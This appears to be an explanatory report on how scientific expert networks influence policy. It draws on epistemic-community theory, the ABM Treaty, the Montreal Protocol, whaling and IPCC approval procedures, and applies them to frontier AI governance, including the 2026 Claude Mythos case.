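# How scientific expert networks influence frontier AI policy

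## What are scientific expert networks, and how can their influence be shown?

Scientific expert networks are groups of specialists who share knowledge of a technical subject and bring it to the people who make decisions about it. Their members may work in universities, companies, public agencies or charities, often in several countries. Governments have consulted them about nuclear arms, whaling and the ozone layer, and now consult them about frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. General-purpose models can do many kinds of task, and the European Union's AI Act regulates them as a separate category. A model stops being "frontier" when better ones arrive, but governments still use the term in official texts. iTnews' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable and Mythos AI models* reports that a US executive order of mid-2026 invites developers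 to offer "covered frontier models" to the government. Some experts advise through an advisory body, a group that a decision-maker appoints to give advice but that has no power to make the decision.

A case from April 2026 shows why officials need expert help. Anthropic, a US developer, restricted its new model Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners because it believed the model could make large-scale cyberattacks more likely. Claudia Plattner, head of the German cybersecurity agency BSI, had to judge what the model meant for her country's security. The BSI was talking to Anthropic and had learnt something about how the model worked, but had not been able to test it. Most of her counterparts elsewhere had less information. POLITICO asked officials at eight national agencies in Europe, and only the BSI confirmed any talks, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for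 Europe's AI safety apparatus*. A spokesman for the Dutch agency, quoted in Antena 3's *Mythos, AI-ul capabil de atacuri cibernetice la scară largă*, said it was hard to verify how much the vulnerabilities mattered without technical details.

The British government knew more about Mythos. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested the model and published an assessment, which reported a marked advance over earlier models but left open whether Mythos could break into well-defended systems. Roughly 200 organisations had the preview by June, according to *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026). ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got a version to test only in September, and not the newest one, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

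So Plattner depended on other people's knowledge, and the company whose product she was judging had much of it. Long before AI, political scientists were studying whom officials in her position ask and whether the answers change what those officials do.

### Epistemic communities

The standard account comes from Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on experts and international policy. Peter Haas, a political scientist, defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Four shared things hold it together. An imaginary group of researchers who study AI-assisted hacking can illustrate them:

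1. **Values.** Members share principles that give them a reason to act. The hacking researchers think that preventing attacks on hospitals justifies a delay in releasing a model.
2. **Causal beliefs.** Members agree on what leads to what. The researchers believe that a model which finds software flaws unaided makes attacks cheaper, and that early testing gives defenders time to repair the flaws.
3. **Tests of validity.** Members agree on what counts as good evidence in their field, for instance repeated trials on targets that the model has not seen before.
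4. **A policy aim.** Members direct their skills at a common set of problems in the belief that people will be better off. Here the aim is compulsory testing before release.

This definition is demanding. *Epistemic Communities* (Dunlop, 2011) reviewed two decades of work on the idea and found that few studies checked for all four elements. Most used "epistemic community" for any group of experts who give policy advice. The distinction matters for AI because eminent scientists who all talk to governments may hold quite different causal beliefs. "Expert network" is the safer term until someone has checked a group for all four elements.

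Haas also proposed a causal chain with three links: uncertainty, interpretation and institutionalisation.

Expert influence starts when decision-makers do not know what their choices will lead to. Officials do not always notice this uncertainty, and in Haas's account it often takes a crisis to make them look for help. Uncertainty also weakens the usual forces of politics, because a minister who cannot tell who will gain or lose from a rule cannot easily tell who her allies are or which policy serves her own interest. Established procedures may not guide her either.

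Experts then interpret the problem. Besides supplying raw data, they describe how a process works and what will probably follow from acting or not acting. They may tell a government what its interests are, or draw attention to features of the problem from which officials work out those interests themselves. They may also rule out options, which gives them considerable power even when a minister chooses freely among those that remain.

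In the last step, members of the community take posts in ministries, regulators and international secretariats, or help design new institutions, and their view of the problem becomes part of how those bodies work. That view can then outlast the crisis that brought the experts in. Haas expected a group in that position to keep its influence until a later crisis cast doubt on its advice.

He argued that how far states follow expert networks still depends on the distribution of power among states. One study in the same journal issue suggested that expert agreement had influenced policy only in areas that were not politically contested. This may limit expert influence on frontier AI policy, since heads of government now discuss frontier AI in public.

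### Lobbies, professions and social movements

Haas distinguishes epistemic communities from other groups that bring knowledge to governments and want something from them by the beliefs their members share. People in a lobby or a social movement share aims, but they need not agree on how the world works. Members of a profession share methods and much causal knowledge without sharing a political purpose. Economists as a whole are a profession, whereas Keynesian economists working together on a programme of policies may be an epistemic community. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, adds that an epistemic community's policy goals have to come from its expert knowledge, and that the community loses its authority if its audience believes they come from elsewhere.

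Haas also offers a behavioural test. If evidence undermines an epistemic community's causal beliefs, he expects its members to withdraw from the policy debate, whereas a lobby would continue. The test is attractive because it looks at conduct, but it is hard to apply. Decisive contrary evidence rarely appears when it is needed, and experts can disagree in good faith over whether it has appeared.

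A deeper objection is that experts' politics may shape their expert views. Dunlop cites a survey of nuclear scientists in the United States and EU member states which found that their policy preferences varied with both their country and their place on the left-right spectrum. She also points to European and American expert groups that interpreted the same evidence on growth hormones in farming differently, and whose interpretations were then used to justify different policies. The scientific advice a minister receives may therefore depend on which scientists she asks, though this does not make those scientists lobbyists.

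### Three uses of expertise

So far the story has officials seeking advice because they want to know something. They often have other reasons. Boswell (2008), in *The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge*, distinguishes three uses of expertise:

- **Instrumental use** helps an organisation to solve a problem. Officials have a gap in their knowledge and adjust what they do when experts fill it.
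- **Legitimising use** lends authority to the organisation itself. Officials who can show that they draw on research have a stronger claim to their budget and their remit.
- **Substantiating use** backs a position that the organisation already holds, usually against opponents.

Boswell, who studies migration policy, expects each use of knowledge under different conditions. Public bodies have most reason to use knowledge instrumentally when the public judges them by results, and to use it for legitimacy when the public judges them by their words and decisions. Substantiating use requires a contested policy and an audience that accepts that evidence can settle the dispute, because there is no point in citing a study to people who think the question is one of values.

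The uses can be told apart by how decision-makers treat research. In instrumental use, they choose the research topics, read the findings closely and have no particular interest in publicity. In legitimising use, they have loose ties to researchers and publicise the research a good deal. In substantiating use, they publicise research selectively and care more about its conclusion than its method. Boswell applied the scheme to the European Commission's work on immigration. She chose this case because it favoured symbolic uses, so her study shows that such uses are possible but provides little evidence of how common they are.

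The traces can mislead when an organisation has two motives at once. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, British ministers gave daily press conferences alongside scientific and medical advisers (Boswell, 2020, *The return of the expert*). This kind of publicity helps legitimise decisions, but the ministers also badly needed to know what the virus would do.

The same ambiguity applies to a decision about AI. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two later models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after Amazon researchers reported a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses, and the department lifted the controls on June 30, according to Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. The sequence of events is consistent with the report having changed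 officials' minds, but it may also have given them grounds for a restriction they already favoured.

Haas noted that leaders sometimes consult experts to justify a policy, or to have someone share the blame if it fails, but that these experts may still move the policy in a direction the leaders had not planned.

### Seven channels

Experts reach decision-makers by several routes, and each gives them a different footing.

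| Channel | How it works |
|---|---|
| International assessment | Experts from many countries review the evidence and write it up for governments |
| Statutory panel | A law creates a group of experts and sets its duties, as the AI Act does with the EU's Scientific Panel |
| Commissioned report | A government asks chosen experts to answer a particular question |
| Staff inside government | Specialists take jobs in ministries, regulators or public institutes |
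| Meetings between rival states | Scientists from competing powers talk, with or without officials in the room |
| Public statement | Experts sign a letter or speak out, and address voters as well as politicians |
| Independent testing | An organisation outside the developer tests a model and reports what it found |

In Haas's terms, staff inside government come closest to the last link of the chain, because they are present when colleagues draft the options. A public statement can contribute at the first link by creating the shock that leads officials to seek advice, but its signatories don't control whose advice officials take.

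### Access, uptake and influence

This report uses three terms to describe what experts achieve through these channels. **Access** means that decision-makers hear the experts. (This is different from an agency's access to a model, as in the Mythos case.) **Uptake** means that decision-makers cite or copy what the experts produced. **Influence** means that a decision would have been different without the experts.

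Access is the weakest evidence of the three, because an official can listen to experts and then do what she had already planned. Uptake is stronger evidence because it shows that someone in the ministry read the document and used it, though perhaps only to make a policy look well supported. People usually want to know about influence, but nobody can observe it directly, because it depends on comparing the actual decision with the one that would have been made without the experts.

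The steps do not always come in order. A scientist may change a minister's mind with an argument that no document records, or persuade her to drop a bad clause that the public never sees. In April 2026 the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI had already acted on its findings from testing Mythos. He is in a position to know, but to check his claim of influence, an outsider would need to know what the action was and whether the institute or its ministry would have taken it anyway.

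Haas called the methods for such checks "straightforward but painstaking". Researchers identify the members of the network and their beliefs from early publications, testimony and interviews. They follow what the members did and whom they met, look for credible outcomes that the experts' involvement ruled out, and test rival explanations of the decision. Political scientists call the core of this work process tracing, which means testing a causal claim about one case by checking each step between the supposed cause and the outcome. Haas also asked researchers to compare countries where the network was active with countries where it was not, and to compare the periods before and after it became active.

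### An invented case

Suppose a country called Arden suffers a serious AI-assisted cyberattack in January. In March, a panel of scientists recommends compulsory testing of frontier models before release. In October, parliament passes a law requiring such testing, and the law's preamble cites the panel twelve times. Did the panel change parliament's decision?

There are at least three explanations. The panel may have persuaded the minister. She may have already decided and wanted scientific support to justify her decision, which would be Boswell's substantiating use. Or the attack may have pushed the government towards compulsory testing whatever the scientists wrote.

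The twelve citations do not help to choose between the first two explanations. If, to use made-up numbers, a law like this would cite the panel in nine cases out of ten whether the panel had persuaded the minister or she only wanted political cover, the citations give no reason to favour either explanation. If Boswell is right about publicity, a count of citations may even mislead, because officials who use research as cover have a strong reason to advertise it, while those who use it to solve a problem have little. Haas's article illustrates the problem with counting citations. Dunlop found 638 publications that cite it, spread over 54 disciplines, but hardly anyone in that literature applied his definition.

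Researchers who use process tracing look for evidence that would be surprising if the rival explanations were true. Suppose a researcher finds two drafts of the law in the ministry's files. Testing is voluntary in the February draft but compulsory in the April draft, where a note in the margin refers to the panel's argument. Suppose also that such drafts would turn up in seven cases out of ten if the panel had persuaded the minister, and in one out of ten if she had already decided. Finding them multiplies the odds in favour of persuasion by seven, so an observer who began at even odds should now think persuasion seven times as likely as the panel having served as cover. A January memo in which the minister promises compulsory testing to a colleague would have greatly lowered those odds.

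The drafts are weaker evidence against the third explanation, that the attack caused the change. The February text came after the attack and still made testing voluntary, but public anger may not have influenced the ministry until April. Neighboring Brevia offers a comparison because it suffered the same attack and has a similar industry and government, but no panel. If Brevia keeps testing voluntary, the case that the panel had influence is stronger, but if it also makes testing compulsory, the attack was probably enough to cause the change.

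Brevia's officials may have read the work of Arden's panel and taken the idea from it. If so, the two countries ended up with similar policies because the scientists were influential, yet a simple comparison would show no effect. Haas expected ideas to spread between governments in this way, so a researcher also has to trace how Brevia reached its policy. Few scholars have done this. Cross complains that most work on epistemic communities examines a single case, which makes it hard to say why some networks achieve more than others. She hypothesizes that more cohesive networks achieve more, but testing this would require studying several networks in several countries.

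Even a complete set of ministry papers could mislead a researcher if it began in March. Dunlop warns that a group of experts may refine its position beforehand to gain a hearing. Arden's panel might first have wanted a ban on the riskiest models, learnt that the minister would never accept one, and settled on testing because she would accept that. The government would then have adopted the panel's advice in full, but the minister would have partly shaped that advice. To find that out, the researcher would have to read the panel's early drafts as well as the ministry's.

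## When have expert networks changed international agreements?

Researchers rarely have successive drafts and margin notes that show how experts changed an agreement. Most have to work from published theories, appointments, minutes of meetings and what participants remember. The 1992 journal issue that Haas introduced contains two studies using such evidence that credit experts with shaping a treaty, one on missile defence and one on the ozone layer, as well as two cases in which experts achieved less.

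### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which each promised to build almost no defences against the other's nuclear missiles. American specialists had concluded that both sides would be safer without them. Suppose, for illustration, that each side has 1,000 missiles and a surprise attack would destroy 900 of the victim's. The remaining 100 could still devastate the attacker, so neither side attacks. If one side then built a defence that could stop 100 missiles, it would have little protection against a full attack, but it could strike first and block the weakened retaliation. Foreseeing this, the other side would build more missiles or fire early in a crisis. The specialists called a balance without such temptations "stable".

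In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) traced this idea from a group of American strategists and scientists to the treaty. He argued that leaders depended on such experts because there had been no nuclear war to learn from, so leaders based their expectations on the experts' theories and models.

The development of the theory is the earliest step and the easiest to document. The economist Thomas Schelling and the engineer Jerome Wiesner were among the specialists who worked on arms control around 1960, and in 1961 Schelling and Morton Halperin published a book that made the case for stability. The theory therefore came before the treaty and was not invented afterwards to justify it.

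People who held these ideas then brought them into government. President Kennedy made Wiesner his science adviser in 1961, and Congress created an arms-control agency the same year. In June 1967, the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, argued against missile defence to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in New Jersey. This is good evidence that the theory had reached the top of the American government, but it had not settled policy. Three months later, McNamara announced a limited missile defence, which he justified by the threat from China.

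This account is weakest on the Soviet side. Scientists from both countries had met since 1957 at the Pugwash conferences, which were private meetings on nuclear weapons (American and Chinese AI specialists now hold similar meetings). Soviet participants heard the argument against missile defence there, but in 1967 Kosygin rejected it and told McNamara that defence was moral and attack was not. Five years later his government signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Adler describes what happened in between as the spread of American ideas to the Soviet Union.

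The superpowers' own interests are a rival explanation for the ABM Treaty. The United States had started to build its own missile defense system by 1972, and Soviet leaders may simply have wanted to stop a technological race that they expected to lose. President Nixon also had reason to bargain, since the Senate had come within one vote of blocking his system in 1969. *The purposes of arms control* (2018) further complicates Adler's account by distinguishing three purposes. People who think that groups at home drive countries to war want disarmament, people who blame the weapons want stability, and people who blame a hostile rival want a treaty that leaves their own side ahead. The ABM Treaty's creators and supporters advanced all three. On this reading, the experts' theory of stability was only one of several reasons to sign.

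Interests can explain why both governments wanted some agreement by 1972, but they explain its form less well. The treaty tightly limited defences, while the accompanying Interim Agreement only froze the numbers of missile launchers and let both sides add warheads. A government that merely wanted to save money or slow its rival could have bargained for many other combinations. Schelling's theory would predict the priority given to limiting defences, and it is hard to see where negotiators would have got it without the theory. Adler's claim is therefore best supported as a claim about what the American side proposed. To show that the experts also persuaded Moscow, a historian would need Soviet papers in which officials adopt the argument before American deployment gave them another reason to bargain.

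The theory lost influence even in Washington. According to the historian James Cameron, Schelling was complaining by 1985 that arms control was no longer aimed at stability, its original goal. The ABM Treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. In September 1987 governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

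*Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), Haas's case study, credits a transnational community of atmospheric scientists and concerned policymakers with much of the timing and strictness of the rules. Haas conducted more than thirty-five interviews between 1988 and 1990 and used files from the US State Department and the UN Environment Programme. *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a diagram based on his work, lists the community's members. They include Rowland and Molina, Robert Watson of NASA (who later chaired the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change), Paul Crutzen in Germany, Joseph Farman of the British Antarctic Survey, and two State Department officials, John Negroponte and Richard Benedick.

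Benedick was the chief American negotiator, so if he counts as a member of the community, the claim that the community influenced the American position is partly true by definition. It is more useful to ask how a diplomat came to hold the scientists' view, and whether another diplomat in his post would have acted differently.

The sequence of events fits Haas's account fairly well:

1. **1974 to 1982.** The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. The European Community adopted milder measures in 1980 and 1982.
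2. **1985.** Farman and two colleagues reported large losses of ozone over Antarctica, which the existing models had not predicted.
3. **1986.** NASA, the World Meteorological Organization and other bodies published a three-volume assessment of the atmosphere. In November the State Department set out its principles for an international agreement.
4. **1987.** Scientists met under UN auspices to compare what their models projected for different CFC controls. Negotiators agreed the protocol that September.
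5. **1988 to 1990.** A new assessment followed, the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency called for a total ban, and in June 1990 ninety-three countries agreed to one.

The 1987 comparison of models is probably the best evidence that scientists shaped the details of the agreement, because they were testing the options under negotiation. Negotiators could not have worked out the effects of those options alone, since the models covered a hundred years and their results were very sensitive to emissions. In one comparison, CFC growth of 2.5 per cent a year produced health effects 90 per cent greater than growth of 1.2 per cent did.

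Governments also signed the agreement before the evidence was conclusive, so they were not simply responding to proof. A month later, in October 1987, the Harvard scientist Michael McElroy told the US Senate that there was no longer reason to doubt that industrial chlorine was largely responsible for the change over Antarctica.

The strongest rival explanation is commercial. The American company DuPont was the world's largest CFC producer. An international limit would bind its European competitors and could create a market for substitutes, where DuPont's research gave it an advantage. American firms also had reason to want common rules because they were already subject to the spray-can ban. DuPont publicly supported international limits in 1986, before the treaty.

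This explanation is partly right. Haas himself thought the community's most important achievement was to influence the United States and DuPont, whose actions then changed the situation that other governments and companies faced. But DuPont did not have a full range of substitutes ready to sell. It had cut back its search for them around 1980, when new rules looked unlikely, and one of its chemists was still reporting progress on alternatives in *Science* in 1990. The hope of selling substitutes made it cheaper for DuPont to promise to stop making CFCs, but does not explain why it did so in March 1988. Early that month its chairman told three senators that the science did not call for dramatic cuts. A NASA-led panel then reported that ozone was already declining over populated parts of the northern hemisphere, and DuPont made its promise within days.

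British scientists had discovered the Antarctic ozone losses, yet the British government resisted strict controls in 1987 and could block a common European position. It changed its policy in 1988, after reports from its own panel of ozone scientists. The British and American governments had access to the same published findings but wanted different things, so knowledge alone cannot explain the difference. Allies inside the State Department might explain it, as might the different positions of British and American chemical companies.

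American pressure also mattered. Senators introduced CFC bills in 1987, and Benedick agreed at a hearing that they had helped him negotiate a strong treaty. Haas's case therefore holds up only in part. Scientists created the issue and helped set the terms of the bargain, while American power and DuPont's change of position made other countries more willing to accept it. It is harder to say how much stricter the scientists made the protocol, partly because many of the people who could tell Haas had an interest in the answer.

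### Whaling and the postwar economy

Scientists had a formal role in the International Whaling Commission but, for much of its history, little influence. In *Whalers, cetologists, environmentalists, and the international management of whaling* (1992), M. J. Peterson examined how cetologists (scientists who study whales), whaling industry managers and environmental campaigners competed for governments' attention. She found that cetologists shaped particular decisions only in the late 1960s and early 1970s. The industry had more influence than they did before that period, as did environmentalists after it.

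Access does not explain this pattern, because trained cetologists represented the United States on the commission from 1949 to 1970, and the industry still had the upper hand for most of that time. Their science was weak at first. A leading fisheries expert recalled that there were almost no quantitative studies of whale stocks in 1955. Better methods helped the cetologists win stricter management rules in 1974. The science kept improving, but the ban on commercial whaling that the commission adopted in 1982 owed more to the campaigners than to the cetologists. *Science and policy in the International Whaling Commission* (2019) describes a similar course, in which improved advice first helped move the commission towards conservation and then had little influence once its members had split into hostile camps.

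Peterson also thinks the cetologists kept the most extreme options out of consideration throughout, both the heaviest catches in the 1940s and 1950s and the strictest protection later. That may be true, but it is hard to test because the evidence would be proposals that nobody made. American efforts to make other countries comply were central to the outcome in both 1974 and 1982.

In the same issue, John Ikenberry examines the postwar economic settlement between Britain and the United States. Economists and officials in both countries shared Keynesian ideas about how governments should manage money and employment, and their agreement helped produce the Bretton Woods system of 1944, which included the International Monetary Fund. Cross lists this among the cases in which experts persuaded governments. Haas based his warning on the same case, saying that expert agreement may matter only where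 there is little political conflict.

British and American negotiators had deadlocked over trade, where Britain wanted to keep preferential tariffs within its empire and powerful interests on each side stood to lose. They made progress on exchange rates and lending, which few voters followed. The experts did influence the monetary agreement, but politics decided which subject they could influence. Studying only the monetary talks would therefore greatly overstate the experts' power.

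### What critics say

Researchers can easily make that mistake across a whole literature if they mostly study agreements that experts wanted and got, because any feature those cases share will look like a cause of success. Cross notes that Anthony Zito, who studied European policy on acid rain, admitted to choosing an easy test of expert influence. The 1992 authors deserve some credit for including the whaling and postwar cases beside the successes, but they left out most of the attempts that achieved nothing. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers* covers some of the missing cases. In the 1990s, a network of scientists and strategists, of the kind Adler described, supported several programmes of nuclear cooperation between the United States and Russia. Many eventually faltered, and observers often blamed high politics and changing national interests.

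Politicians also choose their experts. Kennedy appointed Wiesner, and Adler himself writes that the American government selected the arms-control theories as its basis for negotiation. Other qualified people would have advised otherwise. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter, for example, defended missile defence before the Senate in 1969. In an extreme case of selection, South African President Thabo Mbeki appointed an AIDS panel in 2000 that included scientists who denied that HIV causes the disease. The political scientist Jeremy Youde has described a "counter-epistemic community" in South Africa.

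Experts chosen in this way can still have influence, but a researcher has to show more than that officials agreed with them. Adler's case would be stronger if the experts had persuaded an official who did not already share their view. Kosygin's change of position is therefore important, but unfortunately there is little evidence of what caused it.

Other critics in Cross's review doubt that experts get their way through knowledge at all. David Toke and Ronald Krebs think scholars have assumed too readily that experts can reach decision-makers, and have neglected competitors who may be more convincing. James Sebenius and Claire Dunlop argue that experts need political coalitions and end up bargaining like everyone else. The ozone case partly supports them, since the scientists needed Benedick, Congress and DuPont, although those allies would have had nothing to bargain over without the scientists'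 theory.

Cross criticizes scholars for studying almost only scientists and economists. She would also count diplomats and other professionals, in government or outside it, and she cites research that treats religious leaders in South Africa and Northern Ireland as epistemic communities. Her broader definition adds cases, but it also makes it easier to find an epistemic community behind any agreement.

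### Cross's emphasis on cohesion

She answers the critics by asking how strong an epistemic community is, rather than whether one exists. She expects strength to come mainly from internal cohesion. Members who share training, professional standards and personal ties can settle their differences in private and then present a shared position. Officials are more likely to trust that position because it looks like the considered view of the people who know the subject best.

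The ozone scientists seem to have seen themselves as a distinct group. One told Haas that the group's opponents were "Martians" with a different standard of values. The arms controllers Adler studied were less united. He found that they were several factions, held together by common ground against shared rivals. But they agreed that missile defences could make war more likely, which was the point under negotiation. Agreement on the disputed point may therefore be enough, even when members disagree about much else.

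Cohesion is hard to judge in hindsight, because successful groups look united and members of failed ones have good reason to recall their quarrels. A fair test of whether cohesion increases influence would measure it from what members wrote before anyone knew the outcome. The test would also have to allow for the political setting, as Cross says, since even slight influence over a bitterly contested policy may be impressive.

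### Conditions to check against AI

In *Epistemic communities, world order, and the creation of a reflective research program*, their conclusion to the 1992 issue, Adler and Haas argued that cooperation may depend on states using their power to support practices that experts helped create. The four cases suggest further conditions, but they are too few and too selectively chosen to show that any condition is necessary. Each condition is still worth checking for a given AI policy, because it may be absent.

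| Condition | Basis in the cases | What to check for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders have not yet decided what they want | No leader had experience of nuclear war; Zito found experts more influential early, before the costs of change were known | Had the government taken a position before the experts advised it? |
| Experts agree on a causal claim that points to a policy | Missile defences invite attack; CFCs destroy ozone | Can they state such a claim about frontier models, and do most of them accept it? |
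| Allies hold posts in which they shape the options | Wiesner in the White House, Benedick in the State Department | Who holds such posts, and which proposals did they change? |
| A powerful state presses others to comply | American pressure over CFCs and whaling | Does the United States or China attach rewards or penalties to the proposal? |
| The affected companies can live with the rule | DuPont expected to sell substitutes | Could the leading developers comply without falling behind their rivals? |
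| No stronger group controls the issue | Industry and then campaigners outweighed the cetologists | When policy changed, whose demands did it follow? |

Some of these conditions work against each other. A crisis may make leaders look for advice, but it also attracts companies, campaigners and opposition parties, who make it harder for experts to be heard. The cetologists had only a few years between the decline of one strong rival and the rise of another. For AI, the answers in the last column need dates, because a condition that held when experts published their advice may have changed by the time the government decided.

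## What makes governments use the findings of a scientific advisory body?

Experts can do little about most of those conditions, such as whether a great power presses other countries to comply. But governments can choose how to set up an advisory body, and researchers have compared many such bodies to find out how much the choice matters.

In the best-known comparison, researchers at Harvard's Global Environmental Assessments project studied why some scientific assessments change what people think and do while others have no effect. These assessments are structured reviews of evidence that appointed experts write for policymakers. The case studies they published in 2006 included early work on climate change, biosafety, long-lasting pollutants, and sea-level rise in Maine and Hawai'i.

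*Information as Influence*, by Clark, Mitchell and colleagues, argues that an assessment's influence depends on whether its users judge it salient (relevant to a decision they face), credible (technically sound) and legitimate (fairly produced). Different users can judge the same assessment differently. For example, chemists may find a report on pollutants credible while a government whose scientists had no part in it thinks it unfair.

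An assessment has to reach a threshold on all three. Suppose a minister asks biologists how much cod her country's boats may catch next year. If they send her an excellent study of cod genetics, further peer review will not make it more useful to her.

Raising one quality can also lower another. The minister would like a single figure, but if the evidence supports only a wide range, giving one would make the report more salient and less credible. If she invites fishing crews to join the panel, they will probably think the process fairer, but other biologists may suspect that the crews pushed the figure up. Sometimes one step raises two qualities, for instance if the crews also bring catch records that the biologists lacked. Cash, Clark and colleagues, in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, looked for such trade-offs and joint gains in American water management, international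 farm research, El Niño forecasting and North Atlantic fisheries.

The scheme is useful for diagnosing what went wrong with an assessment, but it is hard to test. If a researcher decides that a report was salient because ministers paid attention to it, the claim that salience leads to use is nearly true by definition. In a fair test, researchers would ask users for their judgements before those users made the decision.

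### How the IPCC writes a report

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, has spent more than thirty years trying to satisfy both scientists and governments. The UN's new scientific panel on AI draws inspiration from it, as Bommasani (2025) notes in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*. An IPCC report goes through five stages:

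1. Governments set the task. They decide whether to have a report and when, and they approve an outline with chapter titles and topics.
2. Governments and other organisations nominate authors. A Bureau of experts then selects from the nominees, looking for expertise and for a mix of countries, disciplines and institutions, and of men and women.
3. The authors draft the chapters, and experts and governments comment. One lead author's account, in *Defogging Climate Change Communication*, describes 12 to 15 scientists working on each chapter through three drafts. The sixth round of reports had 782 authors and almost 200,000 review comments.
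4. Once the full report is complete, governments send written comments on a draft of its short summary for policymakers, and the authors revise it.
5. Government delegates and authors meet, usually for a week, and go through the summary line by line until no delegate objects.

The last stage is unusual. The chair puts a sentence on the screen, delegates ask for changes, and the authors reply from a podium. If a few delegates remain unhappy, they meet the authors in a "huddle" at the back of the room. If many are unhappy, a "contact group" meets separately, sometimes for days, with one chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. Delegates who still disagree can have their objection recorded in a footnote or in the minutes, or all the delegates can agree to delete the sentence.

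De Pryck's *Governmental Approval* explains that authors have a good deal of power over wording, because delegates who changed a statement without the authors' consent would expose the IPCC to severe criticism. Authors have less power over deletions, so they can block a false sentence more easily than they can save a true but awkward one. They can still threaten to resign. John Broome, a philosopher who helped write the 2014 synthesis report, recalled that delegates nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice but became more cooperative when its authors threatened to resign. The two sides reached agreement the next day.

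### What approval does to the text

Sir John Houghton, a former chair of an IPCC working group, wrote in 2007 that no change to a summary had ever had a political or ideological motive. But critics have said that the summaries are *by* policymakers rather than for them. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) tested such claims by comparing the drafts and final texts of the eight summaries in the fourth and fifth rounds of reports.

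All eight summaries grew by 17 to 53 per cent between the draft that governments received and the final version. For one summary, on the impacts of climate change, Mach and colleagues also classified each of the 886 revisions by its purpose. The summary's authors made 598 of them before the meeting, in response to written comments, mostly to improve clarity, rigour and explanation. The other 288 were made at the meeting, and policy relevance accounted for 15 per cent of their purposes, compared with 6 per cent for the earlier revisions.

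Most of the work was ordinary editing, and governments usually wanted more text. The exceptions were passages related to countries' bargaining positions. In the fifth-round summary on cutting emissions, the section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233. The same summary also lost three whole figures and ten panels of figures that showed emissions by region or by countries' income. Governments were then negotiating what became the Paris Agreement, in which it mattered a great deal which countries counted as large emitters.

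Counting words has limits, since a single caveat can weaken a finding more than cutting a hundred words. Classifying the purposes of the revisions also takes judgement, and one of the people who did it was Chris Field, who had co-chaired the working group that wrote the impacts summary. He called the approval process "a little jewel" in Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* The count of revisions could still be right, but his role and his praise for the process are a reason for someone else to repeat the classification.

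A bigger gap is that the comparison starts with the draft governments received, so the 886 revisions don't include anything authors had left out before then. Authors know from earlier rounds of comments which statements governments will fight over, and De Pryck says this may lead authors to censor themselves.

### What governments give in return

Defenders of government approval say it makes governments part-owners of the findings. Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, told a UN summit in 2009 that all the world's governments had approved the latest report and so had "full ownership of its contents". Diplomats generally expect that a government that has approved a statement can't dispute it in the UN climate negotiations.

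The expectation didn't hold in 2018, when the United States approved the summary of a report on 1.5 °C of warming but had a statement added to the record that approval "should not be understood as U.S. endorsement of all of the findings". At that year's climate conference, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a text that would have "welcomed" the report. The four countries feared that others would use the report to demand stronger action, which suggests they thought it had some influence. Campaigners seem to agree, because they have begun to use the approved summaries as evidence in climate lawsuits.

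Ownership may also be limited to the few officials who take part. For *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas emissions*, Kenny and Geese (2025) asked 100 British MPs in autumn 2023 by when, according to the IPCC's 2022 report, global emissions had to peak for warming to stay within 1.5 °C. The MPs chose from six dates between 2025 and 2050. Just under 15 per cent picked the right one, 2025, slightly fewer than would have done so on average by guessing at random. About a third chose 2040 or later. A survey of 2,002 members of the British public gave almost the same results.

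The date had been in the headlines, so MPs didn't need to read the report to know it. Twenty-seven per cent of Labour MPs answered correctly, compared with only 8.5 per cent of Conservatives, whose party was in government. Some of those who chose 2050 may have been thinking of Britain's target of net zero emissions by that year. The survey asked about only one finding. It also left out ministers, who are not allowed to give opinions that differ from government policy, so it tells us little about the people who had the most power over British climate policy. But the British government had approved that summary along with everyone else, and most of the legislators who would vote on its climate laws did not know one of the main findings.

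### What scientists on EU committees report

The IPCC is an unusual advisory body. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, had 1,237 expert groups at the beginning of 2007, and most worked with far less publicity than the IPCC. Rimkutė and Haverland (2015), in *How does the European Commission use scientific expertise?*, asked scientists on such groups what had happened to their advice. They turned Boswell's three uses of expertise (to solve a problem, to lend authority to an organisation, or to support a position it already holds) into twelve statements and sent them to 423 scientists in 2011, of whom 120 (28 per cent) replied.

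| Statement | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge went into the legislative proposal | 82% | 8% |
| The department used it to justify choices it had already made | 70% | 16% |
| The department had its own position and looked for arguments in its favour | 44% | 29% |
| The Commission had a clear vision, which the scientists' presence did not change | 35% | 54% |
| The department used it to gain prestige rather than to write the proposal | 18% | 62% |

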